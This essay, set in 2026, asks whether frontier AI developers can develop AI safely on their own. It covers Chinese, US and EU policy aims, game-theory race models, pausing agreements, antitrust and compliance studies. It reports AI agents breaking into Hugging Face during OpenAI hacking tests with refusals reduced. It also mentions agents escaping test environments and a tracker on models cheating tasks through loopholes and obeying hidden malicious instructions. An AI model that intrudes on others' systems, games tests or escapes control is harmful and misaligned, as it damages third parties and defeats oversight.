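# Can the AI industry develop AI safely by itself, and how could governments steer it?

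## What "safe, orderly and healthy" AI development means

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as frontier models. Laws usually define these models by the computation used to train them, their cost, or the developer's revenue. The frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete for customers, staff and capital, and each generation of models can do more than the last, including things that governments have reason to fear, such as breaking into other people's computers. Can these companies keep their models safe by themselves, or does the state have to direct them?

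Some AI company leaders now say they cannot develop AI safely by themselves. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for binding rules in an essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it at length, including the line "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at intellectual work in general, in an essay featured in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

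President Trump takes the other side. On 29 September he and six companies signed the Accord, a voluntary safety pact, and he told reporters that the firms were "really going to be policing each other". Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that President Biden struck a similar bargain with many of the same firms in 2023. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. He argues, in an Axios article reposted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), that big laboratories can absorb fixed costs that the makers of small custom models cannot. Some people who want more regulation also distrust the industry's motives. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that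 AI companies welcome only the rules they have designed themselves.

Anthropic's conduct offers evidence for both sides. The company delayed pretraining its next model (the first, long stage of building one) by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the decision. So a developer can hold back without being ordered to. Anthropic also adopted a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic set itself 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He said the company might lengthen the wait over time. When Anthropic chose the shorter period, no law required its rivals to wait at all.

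### Where the phrase comes from

The wording of the goal comes from China. An early legal example is the Shenzhen People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). Article 5 requires the government of Shenzhen, a technology hub in southern China, to balance AI development against safety and to promote the industry's "healthy and orderly development". Article 10 adds "inclusive and prudent supervision", which sorts new technologies into classes and levels. Both phrases recur with slight changes in the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), a proposal that the legislature has not enacted.

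Xi Jinping endorsed the phrase himself on 25 April 2025. Speaking to the Political Bureau of the Communist Party, he urged the healthy and orderly development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", as worded in Xinhua's English report, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). At that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea, Xi (2025), in *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, asked foreign leaders to promote "sound and orderly" development. At the next year's summit in Shenzhen, Xi (2026), in *Building an Asia-Pacific Community*, described AI as an engine of growth and encouraged its broad application without using the phrase. The omission is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the speech was about trade and regional cooperation.

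Much of the policy described as "safe, orderly and healthy" development has little to do with restraint. Shenzhen's regulations commit the city to guaranteeing electricity and land for network infrastructure, opening public data, funding research and letting companies pilot some low-risk products before standards exist. Xi spent most of his 2025 remarks on chips, basic research, talent, tax and government purchasing, and turned near the end to new laws, early risk warning and emergency response. Article 6 of the Shenzhen regulations makes the same industry officials responsible for coordinating the sector's growth and supervising it. It is fair to ask any government that wants to lead in AI and also police it whether one office can do both jobs well.

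The US government states its aims differently. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order's stated policy is to promote innovation and security in collaboration with the private sector (Federal Register, 2026), and it also refers to "global AI dominance". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order encourages developers to give the government early access to models but does not require it, and that it disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing. None of these aims corresponds neatly to "orderly". The closest match is Trump's complaint that a patchwork of state rules could stifle the industry, which was his reason for an earlier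 order against state AI laws.

American voters do not seem to share the president's priorities. The podcaster Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

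The European Union set out its aims in a law, the AI Act of 2024. Under its first article, the Act is meant to improve the common market, spread the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support innovation. So China, the United States and the EU all want AI that is secure and profitable. They disagree about who decides when those goals conflict. In China the planning state decides, in the United States companies decide with the government as a partner, and in the EU a legislature decides.

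### Three tests

The Chinese slogan is too vague to judge a policy by, but each of its words can be useful once defined.

Development is safe if the chance of severe harm is low. Severe harm means something like mass casualties, crippled essential services, or an AI system that its operators can no longer stop. The chance of such harm is hard to judge, because a year without a catastrophe may reflect good controls or good luck. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from near misses and tests. In 2026 there were many near misses. Sanger observes that nearly all cases of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) behaving badly were discovered only afterwards.

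Development is orderly if testing and repair keep pace with releases, and if companies can find out in advance which rules apply to them. The Chinese documents also tie order to planning; Article 7 of Shenzhen's regulations writes the AI industry into the city's economic plan. The narrower meaning, without planning, suits market economies too. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". Delaying its next model helped Anthropic move staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The figure does not show how serious those issues were, but it suggests that much of the repair work had been waiting for staff to have time.

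Development is healthy if newcomers can compete, investment goes into something useful, and the benefits reach people well beyond the owners of the leading firms. Sacks's point about fixed costs is relevant here, and so is a complaint from smaller laboratories. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they were unhappy that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models. Heavy investment is not enough to show that development is healthy. Founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October praised the government's hands-off policy because they expected it to raise profits, but profit is poor evidence that the public benefits.

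A government can do well on safety but badly on the other two tests. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the Trump administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest frontier model, in June 2026 because of security fears. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then appeared to be going to only a small set of American companies, at the government's request. If the fears were sound, these restrictions improved safety by reducing the number of people who could misuse the models. They also kept release from getting ahead of testing. But nobody, not even the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to win approval, which made the rules very unpredictable. The few companies with access also had a tool that their competitors could not buy.

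This is one commentator's reading, and the executive order itself describes a voluntary scheme. The commentator is a former White House staffer who says they are not speaking for OpenAI. Their account is more credible because they consider the security concerns legitimate. They object to a restriction without a standard, which a government could fix by publishing one.

### Who is involved, and some terms

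In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox*, OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of the models behind the agents, with their usual refusals reduced. Hugging Face was harmed by an experiment it had no part in deciding to run. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than those who make the decision.

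Customers also face an information gap, which exists when one party knows something that another needs to know to choose well. Most businesses that use AI build on a model that another company trained, and they know little about its flaws beyond what that company chooses to tell them. Sachin Panicker, chief AI officer of the software firm Fulcrum Digital, told Business Standard that a customer's own controls are only as strong as the transparency of the model's provider. The same gap exists between developers and regulators, the public agencies that write or enforce rules.

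Governments have set up public testing institutes, whose technical staff examine models directly, partly to narrow that gap. The American one began under Biden as a small unit in the Commerce Department, and Sanger calls it "a bit player" in the current debates, whereas Britain's is far larger and more powerful.

Self-regulation means that an industry or a company sets, monitors and enforces its own rules. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry-funded body makes and enforces the rules, but a government agency can overrule it, so the industry does not have the final say when a rule becomes expensive. American stockbrokers have worked under such an arrangement for decades.

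In an external audit, an outside body assesses whether a company's safety controls exist and work. The auditor examines the company's procedures rather than testing what a model can do. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a good case for combining audits with self-regulation. It argues that specialists can spot a faulty process before it hurts anyone, that companies can change their methods as the technology changes, and that if something goes wrong, the audit record helps a court tell recklessness from honest accident. The argument depends heavily on the auditor's independence, but under the Accord each company picks its own auditor.

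A licence is government permission that a company needs to train or release a model. Sanger notes that drug makers cannot approve their own drugs and Boeing cannot certify its own aircraft. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a system close to the one used in aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory tests (summarised in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

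### The instruments, from least to most compulsion

Governments can combine these tools, and most serious proposals do. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's plan of November 2026 includes risk assessments, independent testing with a power to block, outside evaluators inside the companies, and the waiting period. The ranking of the tools is rough. A voluntary promise can gain some force if the Federal Trade Commission punishes a company for breaking it, a possibility the Cato Institute raises, and a large damages award may frighten a board more than an inspection does. Several of the American examples are bills or planned bills described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and Congress had passed none of them by the start of December 2026.

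1. A company makes a promise, either jointly, as in the Accord, or in a safety framework, its published statement of which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.
2. A government offers money, computing power or contracts to developers who do what it wants, as the Chinese scholars propose in Article 29 of their draft, where public buyers give priority to safe and reliable AI.
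3. An industry body sets standards for its members while a public agency looks over its shoulder and can overrule it.
4. A disclosure law obliges developers to publish or report their safety plans, test results or accidents, and otherwise leaves them free.
5. A mandatory audit sends outsiders in to check, and under the Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, the government would license the organisations that do the checking.
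6. Liability law makes a company pay for harm that it has caused, often through an insurer.
7. Registration, which China uses alongside state planning, requires a company to file an algorithm or AI service with the authorities and in some cases to undergo a security assessment before launch.
8. Mandatory pre-release testing lets officials or approved testers examine a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before customers can use it.
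9. A licensing system goes further and forbids training or release until the government has said yes.
10. An order to stop halts work already under way, and the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary issue one in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk".
11. A ban closes off a whole line of development for everyone, as Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to do permanently with superintelligence.

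## Why competing companies underinvest in safety

How much a government needs to compel companies to develop AI safely depends on what they would do voluntarily. A frontier developer already has reason to be careful, since a catastrophe would ruin its business, and it isn't obvious why competition would make it reckless. The usual explanation comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A hypothetical example with two firms shows how it works.

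### Two firms and a prize

Suppose two firms race to build the next major model, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each firm can be careful, which means testing thoroughly and fixing what it finds, or it can be fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The winner's model causes a disaster 2% of the time if the winner was careful and 20% of the time if it was fast. A disaster cancels the prize and costs each firm 100, whichever one won.

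If both firms are careful, each has a 49% chance of winning the prize of 100 without a disaster and a 2% chance of losing 100, so its expected payoff is 49 − 2 = 47. If both are fast, each firm's expected payoff is 40 − 20 = 20. If one is careful and the other fast, the chance of disaster is 16.4%. The fast firm has a 64% chance of collecting the prize, so its expected payoff is 64 − 16.4 = 47.6. The careful firm has a 19.6% chance, so its expected payoff is 19.6 − 16.4 = 3.2.

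| A firm's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 47 | 3.2 |
| Firm is fast | 47.6 | 20 |

Each firm earns more by going fast, whatever its rival does, so both go fast. Each then gets 20 instead of the 47 it would have gotten if both had been careful, and the chance of disaster is 20% instead of 2%. Neither firm has miscalculated, and these payoffs already include the 100 that each would lose in a disaster. But they don't include harm to anyone else. If a disaster also cost the public 1,000, the public's expected loss would be 20 with two careful firms and 200 with two fast ones, and neither firm would have a commercial reason to care about the difference.

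A penalty of 17 on going fast, charged whether or not disaster follows, changes a firm's better choice from going fast to being careful. The firm now gets 47 by being careful and 30.6 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 3.2 by being careful and 3 by going fast if its rival goes fast. Both firms therefore choose to be careful, and neither pays the penalty.

With a penalty between 0.6 and 16.8, a firm does best to be careful if its rival is careful and fast if its rival is fast. Two firms that expect care from each other therefore stay careful, while two that expect speed keep racing. Most of the pressure to cut corners comes from a rival who is already cutting them. The original example is very close to this case even with no penalty. If the fast firm beat the careful one 79% of the time instead of 80%, two careful firms would have no reason to change.

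### More teams, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c minus s, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

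In a simple model of an AI race, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters relative to skimping on safety. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping, but when µ is small, skimping can win the race.

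Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own. If a team trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the amount trimmed divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss are equal at s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

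If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by e. A narrow lead makes for a dangerous winner. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

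| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

These percentages depend entirely on the chosen µ and e, so they are not forecasts. The direction of each effect is more informative. Adding teams raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, a larger field is less likely to be won by a weak team that takes risks. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. The risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a result the paper describes as surprising.

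The model's main practical suggestion for reducing the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. A competition authority would hate that.

Its teams choose only once, whereas frontier developers release model after model and watch each other constantly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this more closely in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from pausing to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. There is no risk of disaster as long as the leading firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, and it generally becomes more likely the further capability exceeds the limit.

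When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, and profit-seeking firms can keep to the pace of safety research without government involvement. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, as with the two firms above facing a moderate penalty. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint. The later model therefore limits the earlier one's pessimistic conclusion, because a race to the bottom isn't inevitable when rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

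In Fudenberg and Koh's model, competing firms prefer to slow down together only when the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed and α − β is how fast each firm's profit grows when both race. If profits grow 6% a year and safety research moves at half speed, both firms do better by racing until the risk reaches about 3% a year, which adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance of disaster over a decade. Most people would want to slow down at a much lower risk, but the firms keep racing because the model assumes they count only their own lost profits.

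The two models differ on how knowing a rival's strength affects safety. In the one-shot race, that knowledge only helps a team judge how much safety it can keep and still win. In the continuing race, it lets a firm notice when its rival abandons restraint and respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest work until release, since a firm can build a long lead before anyone reacts. Their model fits the industry better, so the case for letting outsiders see internal progress is stronger than the 2013 result suggests. If anything, their model understates that case, because in it a hidden system does no harm until release, whereas OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

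A race game used in recent experiments suggests that competing companies could still underinvest in safety even if each bore the whole risk of its own carelessness. In the game, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes it, two companies each choose a safe or an unsafe step every round. An unsafe step covers 1.5 times as much ground, but a company that takes unsafe steps may lose everything it has earned, while its rival keeps its own winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out the equilibria for companies that are either always safe or always unsafe. The only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe until an always-unsafe company faces a 51.5% chance of losing everything. From there to about 92%, both being safe is also an equilibrium, and above that it is the only one. These thresholds depend on the size of the prize, which is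 large in this game. The finding that falling behind drives unsafe development also fits the invented example, where the firm facing a fast rival has the most to gain from speed.

### What pulls the other way

In the example, an average loss of 17 will make a fast firm careful, whoever imposes it. Customers could leave, staff could resign, or an insurer could raise its premium. If there is only a one in four chance that anybody notices the recklessness, the loss when they do has to be 68 to average 17.

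An older model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), includes some probability that the public finds out a team ignored safety, in which case nobody adopts its product. If customers of the two firms above would likewise desert a fast winner whose shortcuts were exposed, a 1% chance of exposure is enough to keep a firm careful when its rival is careful. When its rival is fast, the chance has to be more than 42%, or about 16% if a careful firm picks up the business that the exposed one loses. Reputation is therefore good at keeping a careful industry careful but much worse at making a reckless one careful, and it works better when customers can switch to a safer firm.

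That last point is roughly how Anthropic sees its own role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls it the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like forces push the others to copy it. His best example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

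This is plausible, because good researchers are scarce and can see things about a laboratory that its customers can't. They can also make trouble when they leave, as Jacob Coxon did in September when he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. But the evidence for the recruiting effect is Amodei's own recollection. thezvi worries that candidates may cite a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. His more serious objection is that Anthropic influences its rivals' standards most when it leads, and leading speeds up the race, a tension that Amodei admits. If the "top" is still too low, thezvi argues, running both races is a bad deal. To attract recruits, a company's safety standard only has to look better than its rivals', even if it is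 inadequate to the actual danger.

Customers mostly punish the faults that hurt them. A bank will drop a model that leaks its data or makes errors in its accounts, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. It would also struggle to tell which models would refuse.

Insurers could in principle charge fast developers higher premiums, so that developers would pay for recklessness before anything went wrong. But insurers would have to be able to tell fast developers from careful ones, and developers would have to want the insurance. A company facing damages larger than its entire value has little reason to insure the excess, because bankruptcy already limits what its owners can lose.

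Relying on fear of regulation creates a smaller version of the original problem. A company that behaves well to head off a new law carries the full burden itself, while its rivals share the benefit. If one of them causes an accident anyway, the law that follows will bind the careful companies too. The fear works better when there are only a handful of companies, each of which knows that its own conduct could decide whether a law is passed, and when they believe the government would act. That belief has been shaky in the United States.

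These pressures can be enough when the harm appears quickly, people can trace it to one company, and its victims can retaliate. A chatbot that insults customers meets all three conditions, and developers fix such problems without being told to. A rare catastrophe meets almost none of them, and it may destroy the market before anyone can tell which company was reckless and punish it.

Meanwhile, investors are paying for speed. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when the leaders of Anthropic and xAI endorsed a slowdown, Anthropic had already filed draft papers for a stock market listing and xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Both firms would sign a treaty but race without one, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do it alone.

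### Can rivals agree to slow down?

If the two firms could bind themselves to be careful, each would be 27 better off. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed such a commitment, in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. AI company staff later backed the idea in a July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Asking for tools first makes sense because, if hidden progress undermines restraint, companies need a way to check on each other before a promise to slow down is worth much.

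Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could cause catastrophic damage. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

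He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, each company would first let in outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The last step would be to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

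Other leaders quickly agreed, in part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. That would be a much weaker agreement than slowing research, because unreleased models can still escape from a test, and companies with a stock of hidden capabilities would be tempted to break the agreement.

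American competition law is another obstacle to a promise to slow down. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the classic example is a cartel that limits output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as competitors agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. The existing exemption for joint research gives only partial protection, and the law firm adds that directors would have to consider their duties to shareholders and possible private lawsuits. Amodei therefore asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

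Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of calls to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he argued that regulation would raise the cost of entering the market and that an exemption would let the companies already there stop competing with each other, as reported in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

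A month earlier he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and pointed to near-weekly releases as a sign of health, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Amodei sees that pace as a symptom of the problem. Both can be right, because competition that benefits customers now may also make a later disaster more likely.

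Ferguson has good reason to be suspicious. Outsiders can't tell an agreement to slow down for safety from an agreement to slow down for profit, and the companies proposing this one are the current leaders. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the same complaint from the right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should police itself, and he notes that the company calling for a slowdown is currently winning. The scope of the request is also disputed. Amodei described it as "narrow", but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies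 had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown.

Other critics think the waiver is unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks without a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share information about cyber threats. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

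They are probably right about conversations. If one company discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, it can almost certainly warn the others. But the 2014 statement covers technical information such as the signatures of an attack, and Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Such coordination is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow companies down, and also the part that most resembles a cartel. A company could ask the Justice Department to review a specific arrangement in advance.

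Even a generous waiver would not reduce the incentive to cheat. The two firms in the example could promise each other to take care, but each would still gain 0.6 by breaking the promise. Good monitoring and the threat of a renewed race might well be enough to deter cheating for such a small gain, but they might not be if the prize were bigger or a rival more desperate. Amodei himself wrote in September that the most effective way to control the pace of frontier development is regulation covering every American frontier company, because it reaches those that won't cooperate. Companies wouldn't need a waiver to obey a legal speed limit, since doing so isn't collusion, and the law could add the penalty that a private agreement lacks. Regulation would not resolve Ferguson's other worry, that rules written with the current leaders in mind may keep out future competitors.

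## What companies have promised and whether they kept it

Frontier developers have made public safety promises since 2023, first to the Biden White House, then at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and most recently in the Accord. None of these promises came with a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have had time to check the older ones, and in 2026 the companies faced several situations in which keeping their promises was expensive.

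### How a safety framework works

The most detailed promises are in safety frameworks, which each company writes for itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published one since the Seoul summit.

A framework is basically a list of if-then rules. The company names a capability threshold, an ability that would make severe harm much easier if a model gained it, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Its staff test new models for that ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company needs a matching safeguard, such as filters that stop customers misusing the model or security that stops thieves copying it. Somebody then decides whether to release the model. If the safeguard isn't good enough, a strict framework commits the company to pause until it is.

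OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger it tracks. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

OpenAI put these rules to use in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classed Astra as its first Critical model, and it began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers can use Astra's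 full abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

So a model reached the highest threshold and OpenAI released it anyway, in a restricted form. That may have been the right decision, if the refusals hold up against determined users, but the company made it alone. A committee of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can override. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, recommends removing the leaders' power to override the committee. It finds Google DeepMind's arrangements even less clear, because outsiders can't tell which internal body could halt a release against executives' wishes. At xAI, it finds no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

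Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. These scores are low, but the standard is demanding, since nuclear engineers have had decades to work out their practices. The study also grades only what companies have written down, so a careless company with a good document can outscore a careful one with a thin document.

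Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and their thresholds often depend on undefined words like "severe". Such vague wording makes the promises very hard to break. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one developer lowers its standards, the others may feel entitled to follow.

### What the compliance studies found

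The most thorough study of whether companies keep their promises covers the older White House commitments. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies promised the Biden administration eight things, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model), and reporting what their models can and cannot do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator if the team found public evidence from the company itself, up to the end of 2024, that it had met the indicator. Two team members scored every item independently and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

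The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, and Google 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored only 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which is hard to distinguish from advertising. They scored 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half made no such products and got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero, and the paper's abstract gives an average of 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, which can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared safety information with the government.

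A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. It may protect its weights very well and prefer not to describe how. A high score may not be due to the commitments, because Wang and colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without them. The early signatories scored 69% and the later ones 45%, but the early ones may already have worked this way before they signed. The study does show that the White House set up no way of checking whether companies kept their promises. Eighteen months after the first signatures, the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised.

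The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies' conduct more broadly. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C− on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI.

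These grades are opinions, and the panel was not neutral about regulation. One member runs a group that campaigns for it. But the ranking is probably sound, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the top three places in the White House study, which used a different method. Companies that publish a lot score better in both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, finds that outside checks on whether developers follow their own frameworks remain limited, partly because of scarce public information and a lack of standard external audits.

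Customers also can't learn much about a particular model from its company's grade. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026 for its own tests. One test measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and two of Anthropic's models cheated 4.1% of the time. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, more than xAI's Grok 4.7, even though Google DeepMind had come third in the July index and xAI had failed it. Yet two other Google models did best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading.

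### The pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. This was the policy's most important promise in a race. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

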